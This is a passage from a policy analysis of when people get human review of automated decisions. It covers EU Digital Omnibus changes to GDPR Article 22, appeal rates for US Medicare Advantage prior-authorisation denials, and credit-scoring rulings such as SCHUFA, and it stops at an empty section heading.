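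That inference is too generous. The law requires meaningful involvement, and "a level of involvement" may be one click. A business survey can't reliably separate the two, since each firm classifies its own system and has a reason to choose the label that brings fewer duties. Definitions also affect the assessment's figures for financial services. Three quarters of UK financial firms reported using AI in 2024, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. If the survey had used the legal definition of automated decision-making, which is no meaningful human involvement, most of the other 98% would have had a person involved, but not meaningfully. More likely, the survey used a looser definition.

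Firms' reports of their own checking have the same weakness. Among businesses that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures cover AI in general, including uses that make no decisions about people, and don't show how often a check changed anything.

The label matters to the loan applicant because it determines what the bank tells her. Suppose an officer approves every refusal without reading it. The decision is still solely automated in law, so she has a right to human intervention. But the bank has classified the system as decision support and believes a human has already reviewed her case, so its letter doesn't mention the right. She would have to find out how the officer works before she could know she had it. If the bank accurately labelled the system "automated", she would have a better chance of reaching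 a person who reads the file.

Public worry about automation may also push firms towards the softer label. The assessment cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

### The EU's unfinished rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. Under the Commission's version, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if it meets one of the same three conditions. A clause added to the contract condition would let a decision count as necessary even if someone could take it "otherwise than by solely automated means".

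The change from a right to a permission drew most of the attention, but it probably matters less than the clause. "May, only where" still rules out every decision outside the three conditions. It even makes the rule easier to read as a prohibition, because a rule about which decisions an organisation may take doesn't look like something an individual has to invoke. An applicant would lose a right expressed as hers, which could weaken her position in an argument with the bank, but the same decisions would be lawful as before, except in the contract cases.

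In those cases the difference could be large. Under the Working Party's approach, a bank had to compare its software with less intrusive ways of deciding, including a loan officer. The Commission's recital 38 removes that comparison. Under it, the possibility of a human decision does not stop the bank from automating, and organisations should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective *automated* solutions. The small lender with a dozen applications a day could compare one scoring program with another without considering its loan officer, and many more applicants would then get human review only if they asked for it.

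The proposal also had a drafting problem. It replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with one, but the paragraph that guarantees human intervention still referred to conditions listed in "paragraph 2". Read literally, the list it referred to no longer existed. A court would surely have looked for the intended meaning, but the problem affected an important safeguard.

The member states negotiate over such proposals in the Council of the EU, and their drafts moved back towards the existing article in stages.

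| Text | Opening rule of Article 22 | Does it matter that a person could decide instead? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR in force | A right not to be subject to the decision | Yes, on the Working Party's reading of "necessary" |
| Commission, November 2025 | The decision may be automated only under three conditions | No |
| Council draft, 20 February 2026, as EDRi read it | No change to the GDPR | As under the GDPR |
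| Council draft, 21 May 2026 | A right not to be subject to the decision, "unless" a condition applies | No, according to recital 38 |

The February draft is the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, concluded in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22 appeared to be gone. In *The Digital Omnibus*, it described the proposal to weaken the article as "no longer present". Agence Europe went further in *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*, judging that the compromise removed all substance from the Commission's plan for the GDPR.

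By May, the Council was amending Article 22 again. Its new draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the right not to be subject to an automated decision. It also repaired the broken reference, so that people would again have an explicit right to obtain human intervention in contract and consent cases. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported the return of the right in recital 38. But the same recital in the Council's draft keeps the Commission's statement that a decision may be automated even if a human could make it, so the draft keeps the old default in form while making it easier for an organisation to depart from it. EDRi's account of February does not cover the May changes, and the opening of the Agence Europe article does not mention the statement that was kept.

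Agreement then took longer than planned. The item came off the Council's agenda at the end of June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists the three subjects in its title as the main open issues, so automated decisions do not seem to have been the obstacle.

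The Council agreed its negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026. Rudl's (2026) *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The May draft shows where the Council was heading on Article 22, but the Council will negotiate from the wording of the mandate, which it agreed five months later, after further drafting. Press coverage focused on other topics. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* leads with the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies.

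None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which Parliament, Council and Commission have to agree on one text (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Parliament seems unlikely to push for the Commission's version, since a joint draft from its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Until the three institutions agree and the changes take effect, the original Article 22 applies. A separate part of the Omnibus, which postponed deadlines in the EU AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, but it did not change Article 22.

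### How other rules divide the cases

Elsewhere, lawmakers have drawn the line between software and people by the type of decision, the stakes or the amount of judgement involved.

| Rule | Who decides if nobody asks for a person | How someone can bring a person in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations on automated decision technology | Software | Opt out of the technology, or appeal to a human reviewer where the business offers that instead | In effect since January 2026; businesses must comply with this part from 1 January 2027 |
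| Quebec's private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | Software | Submit observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision | In force since September 2023 |
| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | Software | Request a review, though the reviewer need not be human | In force since 2020 |
| Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Software at impact levels I and II; an official at levels III and IV | Use the recourse that the department must offer | In effect since 2019; amended in 2025 |
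| Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | An official, unless a law permits full automation and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement | Use the ordinary remedies against administrative decisions | In force since 2017 |
| Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, section 28 | An official or software, as the authority arranges | Use the ordinary appeal | In force since July 2018 |
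| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | A person for suspending or closing a worker's account and for equally harmful decisions | Request a review; the platform must reply within two weeks | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law |

California's rules cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business must generally let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to change the result. Some hiring, work allocation and education decisions are also exempt from the opt-out requirement. An applicant has to choose whether to opt out before the decision, when she may not know that she will need a person, whereas she can appeal after a refusal, when she has a reason to ask for one. Appeals therefore direct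 human review more closely to the people who need it, but they also let the business run every case through software first.

Quebec's law requires the business to give the person an opportunity to put her observations to an employee who could review the decision, but it doesn't expressly require that employee to reconsider it. Brazil's law originally went further, giving people a right to review by a "natural person". A presidential decree removed those words in December 2018. Congress tried to bring back a human reviewer the following year, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business plans unworkable and affect credit risk analysis. A Brazilian bank can therefore answer a request for review by running the case through software again. If the second run uses the same data and model, it will probably repeat any mistake.

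Canada sorts decisions by their effects on rights, health and economic interests, and by how hard those effects are to reverse. A federal department can let software make a decision with brief, reversible effects, but a person must make the final decision when the effects are lasting or hard to undo. This puts reviewers where a missed error does the most harm. It also lets the department's own impact assessment determine whether a person must decide, because a rating of III requires it and a rating of II does not. The Platform Work Directive gives platforms less discretion because it names the decisions that a person must make. For example, a delivery platform can't let software close a courier's account, even if the platform considers the closure reversible.

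The German and Swedish statutes are examples of how the GDPR's exception for authorised decisions can work in practice. Sweden's general law lists automation among the ways an authority can decide. Section 35a of Germany's requires a specific legal basis and excludes decisions that call for discretion, so an authority can't rely on that section alone to automate a choice between several lawful outcomes.

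German tax law also lets taxpayers ask for human review on the return itself, before a decision is made, an option that none of the other rules in the table offers. The tax office may assess a return entirely by software if there is no reason for an official to handle it, and the taxpayer can supply a reason by writing in a free-text field. She doesn't have to wait for a wrong assessment and then find the appeal procedure.

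## How many people ask for human review when they have to ask?

In US Medicare Advantage, where insurers have to count appeals, patients and their doctors appeal about one refusal in nine. Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is the version provided by private insurers. For many expensive treatments, these insurers require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval first. A refusal stands unless the patient or the doctor appeals.

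In some of these appeals, a person has already reviewed the denial, because federal rules require a clinician to review any denial on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers also use AI to review requests, but their published totals don't separate denials that began with software from the rest. The figures therefore measure how often people ask for another review when they won't get one unless they ask.

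### How many denials do insurers reverse?

The latest figures for every step come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation.

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that insurers decided | 52.8 million | |
| Full or partial denials | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
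| Appeals | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Full or partial reversals | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Denials that nobody appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

Multiplying the request rate by the overturn rate gives the share of denials that insurers reversed:

0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

About 9% of denials ended in a reversal, even though four in five appeals succeeded.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can work out from these figures what share of all denials was reversed. The figures also do not show that insurers became stricter between 2024 and 2025, because they cover only six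 insurers, leave out urgent requests, and are weighted by each insurer's enrolment regardless of how many appeals it received.

People appeal even less in some other parts of American health insurance. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, they appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals, so fewer than 2% of denials were reversed. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that customers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2024, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials on appeal. A low appeal rate is less worrying there because the claims are bills for treatment that patients have already had, and insurers often deny them for administrative reasons such as duplicate paperwork.

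### How many wrong denials does nobody correct?

The overturn rate of 80.7% among appealed denials may not hold for the denials that nobody appealed, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. If it did hold, insurers would have left about 2.9 million wrong denials in place in 2024.

The table shows that the results depend heavily on the error rate, which is unknown. It counts every reversal as a corrected mistake and every denial upheld on appeal as correct.

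| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong | Wrong denials never corrected | Share of all wrong denials that appeals correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | about 360,000 | 51% |
| 40% | about 1.5 million | 21% |
| 80.7%, as among appeals | about 2.9 million | 11.5% |
| 100% | about 3.6 million | 9% |

Neither end of this range is believable, but the appeal figures alone can't narrow it much. That requires reading the files for a sample of denials. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed 250 prior authorisation denials from one week of June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share held in 2024, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million denials were wrong. Appeals would have left at least 150,000 of them uncorrected, and more if some reversals went to people whose original denial was right. This estimate is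 rough because the sample was small and five years older than the appeal figures, but the answer is probably in the hundreds of thousands rather than the millions.

Evidence is mixed on whether people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. In June 2026 the inspector general's office published two reports on patients who needed further care after leaving hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles figures from both reports.

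| Type of care, June 2024 | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Where more people appealed, a smaller share won, as we would expect if people with the strongest cases were the most likely to appeal. But in Medicare Advantage, the request rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If the added appeals were weaker, they should have pulled the overturn rate down, but it stayed above 80% in every year. At least some of the people who don't appeal probably have cases about as good as those who do.

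Overturn rates also reflect how insurers behave. Rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. An insurer may give in to an appeal without believing its denial was wrong. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. KFF suggests that some insurers may prefer to concede, especially if they expect few appeals. An insurer that denied 100 requests and gave in to all 11 patients who appealed would still have 89 denials in place.

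That automatic second stage is a form of review by default, though someone has to ask for the first stage. The inspector general's office has suggested that it encourages insurers to look harder at first appeals. There is no automatic second stage in the federal marketplace or in the privately managed plans of Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. In 2025, insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in those Medicaid plans and 43% in the marketplace, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. Medicare Advantage insurers may overturn more denials because they read appeals more closely or because they concede more quickly.

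### Who asks, and what stops the others?

Many people don't know what they can ask for. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Marketplace customers were less likely to know about this right (34%) than people with Medicare (58%), and they also appeal less often. Not knowing about the right may explain part of the difference in appeals, but the two groups also appeal different kinds of denial. Of the insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal.

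Insurers report Medicare Advantage appeals as totals for each contract, so it is impossible to compare request rates by income, education or health. The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Many of these residents would presumably need a relative, a doctor or the home's staff to appeal for them.

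Delay can deter even patients who would probably win an appeal. An initial denial held up care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital, so a patient might reasonably go home instead of waiting. Appeals also take work, some of it by doctors, who have to find records and write letters. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office includes complaints from hospitals in Washington state about denials without clear reasons. A doctor who doesn't know why an insurer refused has to guess what evidence would reverse the decision.

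Most Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, so expecting to lose is a poor reason not to appeal, but patients may not know this. Pessimism is more accurate on the marketplace, where insurers uphold about two thirds of denials on appeal.

A US patient can appeal a denial whether a person or software made it, but a loan applicant who doesn't know that software refused her may never use her GDPR right to human intervention. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how many people use this right or how many succeed. Medicare Advantage appeal rates are a doubtful substitute for those figures, because a patient often has a doctor who can appeal for her, while a refused borrower usually has no one to do so.

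### Making a clinician review every denial

Some lawmakers have responded by requiring human review before a denial takes effect, so that patients don't have to ask for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health plans use AI in their reviews, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Section 422.566(d) of the federal Medicare Advantage regulations requires a physician or other appropriate professional to review such a denial before the insurer issues it. Since 2024, that person must have expertise relevant to the service.

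Other states have followed. Kuzma (2026), in *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states where AI alone may not deny a request on medical grounds. If a law bans only denials by AI alone, an insurer could comply by having a doctor click "deny" under each AI recommendation. A rule that the doctor must decide gives a patient better grounds to object to that practice.

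All of these rules require human review of denials but let software approve treatment without it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the clinician's role is constitutive, because the insurer can't issue a denial without her. But this requirement protects a patient less than it would protect a loan applicant who can wait. If the clinician does nothing, the insurer can't deny the treatment, but the patient still doesn't have it approved.

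The Medicare Advantage figures give some idea of what such a rule achieves. The federal requirement already covered medical denials in 2024, yet insurers reversed four fifths of the denials that people appealed, including 95% of those for skilled nursing facilities. The overall denial rate rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, the first year of the expertise requirement. The requirement didn't necessarily cause the rise, because insurers such as UnitedHealth were also dropping prior authorisation for some services and trusted doctors, and removing requests that they nearly always approved would raise the denial rate among the rest. California's law took effect in 2025, the first year covered by uniform federal figures on Medicaid plans, so there is no earlier year in those figures for comparison.

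### Clinician review in Medicare's AI pilot

Traditional Medicare started its own pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in January 2026. It requires prior authorisation in six states for services the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, requires a human clinician to review every denial. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, although some members of Congress want to stop its funding.

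In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So 58% of the requests that weren't approved at first (22 of every 38) were approved after review. This is the most encouraging evidence for review before denial, because nobody had to appeal. But the software wasn't necessarily wrong about those requests, because a contractor can set its software to approve only the clearest cases and send the rest to a physician. Some doctors may also have supplied missing records after the first submission.

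The same requirement had a very different result in Washington state, where the contractor, Virtix Health, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. In March CMS told Virtix that some of its decision letters were blank or unfinished, and questioned whether its pattern of denials was consistent with the programme's guidance. A clinician's involvement doesn't guarantee a low denial rate, though the mix of requests may differ between states.

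Contractors also have a financial reason to deny coverage, because they receive a share of Medicare's savings. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but how much this deters them depends on how often patients appeal. If WISeR patients appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2024, contractors would lose payment on about 9% of denials. At traditional Medicare's 2022 rates, they would lose it on fewer than 2%. CMS also reduces payments to contractors with poor quality scores, but EFF found the reduction was only 5–10%.

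Delays have been a problem too. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start, and the correspondence doesn't establish that clinician review caused the backlog.

Treatment fell after the pilot began, according to researchers who compared the six states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) notes that the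 records also included patients outside Medicare, so the drop among those the pilot covered may have been larger. The lead researcher, Hannah Neprash, said it wasn't yet clear from the study whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't isolate the effect of clinician review, because prior authorisation and the clinician requirement arrived together. Some doctors may have stopped proposing the treatments, which leaves no denial for a clinician to review or anyone to appeal.

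### When is it better to wait for a request?

Review on request saves reviewers' time. If a careful review took 12 minutes, reviewing all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials from 2024 would take 820,000 hours, compared with about 94,000 for the appeals alone. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is roughly 460 full-time clinicians instead of 50. The proportional saving is large, but an industry that covers 33 million people could conceivably employ 460 clinicians for this work. Complicated hospital cases would take longer than 12 minutes, so the number needed could be several times higher. A shortage of reviewers would be a much stronger argument for review on request in a service that makes billions of small decisions.

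People who ask for review also bring information. KFF notes that a high overturn rate may mean that the original request lacked the documents to justify the treatment. A clinician who reviews the request before the denial has the same incomplete file as the software, and may be right to refuse on that evidence. A doctor who appeals can send the missing scan or explain why a cheaper treatment failed. Mandatory review can't add this information unless the clinician contacts the doctor before deciding.

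That defence is weakest for skilled nursing facilities. The contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of the requests in the inspector general's review, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. If missing documents were the cause, naviHealth could have asked for them before denying the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed only 18% of skilled nursing denials, and the inspector general's office was concerned about the denials that were not appealed.

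## Who reviews a refused loan?

Two firms usually contribute to a loan refusal. A credit agency turns a person's payment history into a score, and the lender's software checks that score against a cut-off, often along with income and other details from the application. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, makes its predictions by assigning each person to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did, according to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruling usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

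A lender can set its cut-off with simple arithmetic. Write q for the share of a group that fails to repay, G for the lender's gain on a repaid loan and K for its loss on a failed one. Lending to the group pays on average only if

(1 − q) × G > q × K, or q < G / (G + K)

Suppose the lender gains £500 on a good loan and loses £7,500 on a bad one. It should then refuse any group in which more than 6.25% of people fail to repay. In a group with an 8% failure rate, it would lose an average of £140 per loan, so it refuses everyone in the group, although 92% would have repaid.

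A refusal can therefore follow the lender's rule correctly and still be wrong about the applicant. A reviewer can improve on it by finding false data, such as somebody else's missed payment on the applicant's record, or by getting information the software didn't have, such as news that the applicant has just started a better job. What she can find and change depends on where she works.

| Where the reviewer works | What she can check | What she can change |
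|---|---|---|
| At the credit agency | The data behind the score and the calculation | The data or the score, but not the refusal |
| At the lender, before the refusal | The application and the score, but usually not how the agency produced it | The decision |
| At the lender, after a complaint | The same, plus whatever the applicant sends in | The decision |

### Two firms, each pointing to the other

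The woman the court calls OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost in 2020, and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

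If only the lender made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, the applicant had no reliable way to get the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. SCHUFA didn't owe it to her. The lender might, but generally couldn't provide it, because it had received the score without an explanation of how it was calculated.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing the score can itself be the automated decision. It applied three conditions from Article 22 of the GDPR:

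- There must be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
- It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

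The third condition limits the ruling to scores on which the lender "draws strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that a score was not obviously a decision, and that the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. A lender that treats the score as one input among ten may fall outside the ruling, though the lender's own software could then be making the automated decision.

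The same test also makes it harder to argue that a loan officer's involvement keeps a refusal from being solely automated. The court considered how strongly the score determined the result, not whether somebody at the bank had signed the refusal. If officers refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, the score can count as a solely automated decision even though a person handled every file.

A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. Applicants usually have no contract with the agency, so in practice it needs their explicit consent or a law that authorises scoring. The CJEU also relied on Recital 71 in holding that any such law must provide at least the safeguards Article 22(3) guarantees in contract and consent cases, including human intervention on request. This makes it harder to justify national laws that offer only an ordinary appeal.

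The ruling is clearer about who must explain the score than about who should review the refused loan. A SCHUFA employee could correct a false entry but couldn't approve OQ's loan.

### What counts as an explanation?

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

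An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, declined to act, although the agency had provided nothing further. CK went back to court, and an expert there proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the answer.

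In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The Austrian court could instead find it enough to tell CK, the person concerned, how far different personal data would have changed the result.

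A refused applicant might learn from such an explanation that she would have passed without an unpaid electricity bill from 2023. If the bill is for an address where she never lived, she knows what to dispute. The CJEU held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons.

An agency can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much of it the applicant may see. Austria's general rule against disclosing trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

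Neither judgment binds British courts, which may take account of CJEU rulings made after 2020 but don't have to follow them.

### A reviewer on request, since November 2026

Germany responded to the SCHUFA judgment by authorising scores. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), passed on 17 April and in force since 20 November, adds a section on scoring, § 37a, to the federal data protection act. For scores that meet its conditions, the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision no longer applies. People can instead contest a decision based on a score, give their point of view and obtain a "decision by a natural person".

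That phrase is stronger than the GDPR's "human intervention" because it requires a person to decide, not merely step in. But a person decides only if the applicant asks. OQ's victory meant that scoring was prohibited unless an exception applied, and the German parliament then created one. The lasting gains for applicants are better explanations, limits on data and a reviewer on request. The section also grants the right against "a controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation responsible for the data, without specifying whether that means the agency or the lender.

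The institute for financial services iff notes in *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026) that the EU directive behind the German act didn't require § 37a. Parliament added it because credit agencies would otherwise have had no secure legal basis for scoring. On request, they must now disclose the data and criteria they used, the weight of the most influential ones, how meaningful the particular score is, and who received it. iff expects this to give substance to a previously very vague right to contest decisions.

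Industry was less happy with the act, which bars scores from using people's names, ages, sex, addresses, social media data and bank account transactions, as well as special category data. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the blanket bans on address and account data, which it said would endanger established methods of preventing fraud. The credit agency CRIF had already argued that parts of an earlier draft breached EU law, according to the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024). A court in Lübeck raised a more basic challenge in September 2025, according to a motion in the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament. It asked the CJEU whether companies may, without consent, send credit agencies the bulk customer data that the agencies depend on.

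The EU's Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 places the duty to review on the lender. Under Article 18(8), when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention from the creditor. This intervention consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

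The word "involves" makes this right broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which is limited to solely automated decisions. The directive doesn't require the rejection to be fully automated, although Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025) summarises the right as one to human intervention after an automated rejection. If an officer approved the software's refusal, the applicant can still ask for a review, even if the lender calls its system "decision support". The lender must also tell her about the right. The article doesn't set a deadline for the review or require a different officer to carry it out.

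Member states had to adopt their national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France as having finished in September 2025. Germany adopted its act almost six months late, but the act still took effect on 20 November 2026. The rights are only weeks old, so nobody yet knows how many refused borrowers will use them.

The directive also wouldn't help everyone who receives a bad score. It wouldn't cover an ordinary phone contract like CK's, which is not a credit agreement. Germany's § 37a would cover it, because it applies to scores used for any contract.

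### Reasons without a reviewer

Under US federal law, a refused borrower has a right to the reasons but no general right to a human reviewer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally requires a lender to notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The lender must either state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

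These reasons can be much less detailed than the explanation the CJEU has in mind. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests giving no more than four, and says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who has lived at three addresses in two years can guess that her time at the latest one was too short, but she can't tell whether six more months would have been enough.

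A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The lender must also tell her that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA told OQ almost exactly the same thing, but in the United States the applicant can still get the reasons from the lender, which is required to give them.

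If a refused applicant disputes an entry in her credit report, the reporting agency generally has 30 days to investigate. A successful dispute corrects the report but doesn't reopen the loan application, so she may have to apply again. Some card issuers reconsider refusals when customers call, but federal law doesn't require it. Mortgage servicing is a narrow exception. Since 2014, struggling homeowners who applied early enough for a loan modification have been able to appeal a larger servicer's refusal, and staff who weren't involved in the first decision must review the appeal.

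In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing Regulation B's rules on discrimination, but not the duty to give reasons. The changes would remove liability for "disparate impact", where a lender's neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without good justification. An applicant would then have one less way to challenge a scoring rule as a whole, and the notice would still explain only her own refusal.

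### Do reasons do the work of a review?

Telling applicants why they were refused works best for catching false data, which is common. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about a quarter of participants found an error in a credit report that might have affected their score. About 5% of participants had errors serious enough that they could have paid more for a loan. An applicant knows better than a loan officer whether she missed a particular payment, so telling her which entry counted against her may catch a mistake more cheaply than having an officer read the file.

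She may even be able to catch it before she applies. Alongside a 2026 reform of its score, SCHUFA has launched a free account that lets people see their current data and score at any time, according to PwC Legal. This helps those who sign up, and probably helps organised people with time to spare most.

Explaining a refusal helps the applicant much less when every entry in her record is true. Suppose the software refuses a woman a loan because she has changed jobs three times in two years. She moved to a higher salary each time, but the software scores her like people who were dismissed. A clear explanation lets her see why the refusal is unfair, but only someone with the authority to override the score can correct it.

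In the earlier hypothetical comparison of defaults, review on request corrected 8% of the errors. If better explanations doubled the request rate, it would correct 16%. That is more than the 5% corrected when every file got a mostly careless review, but much less than the 45% corrected when the review was mostly careful.

### What happens in practice?

Surveys of automation in finance don't show how many refused borrowers reach a person. The UK figures cited earlier come from a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The survey classed about a quarter of the automated uses as semi-autonomous, meaning the software decides by itself but is designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous cases.

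The software doesn't treat a score far below the cut-off as ambiguous, even if the score is based on somebody else's debt. A semi-autonomous system could therefore send borderline applicants to an officer and automatically refuse the people with the most damaging errors on file. The survey covered all kinds of AI in finance, including fraud detection and internal tools, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, in part because they had bought it from someone else. Their reviewers may understand a score little better than the applicant does.

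Appeals by small businesses give a better idea of what reviewers might find. Britain's large banks introduced an appeals process for refused business loans in 2011, and in its first year they overturned about 40% of the refusals that firms appealed. Some of those refusals came from people rather than software, and the firms that appealed may have had unusually strong cases.

German regulators have fined lenders over automated refusals, mainly for explaining them badly. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after the bank's software rejected a credit card application from a man with a good credit score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly answering customers with good credit standing whose card applications its software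 had rejected.

Explanations understandably came first, because a regulator can tell from a letter that the reasons are missing, but not how carefully an officer read the file. If fines continue to follow this pattern, lenders will have more reason to improve their letters than their reviews.

### The lenders' case against manual review

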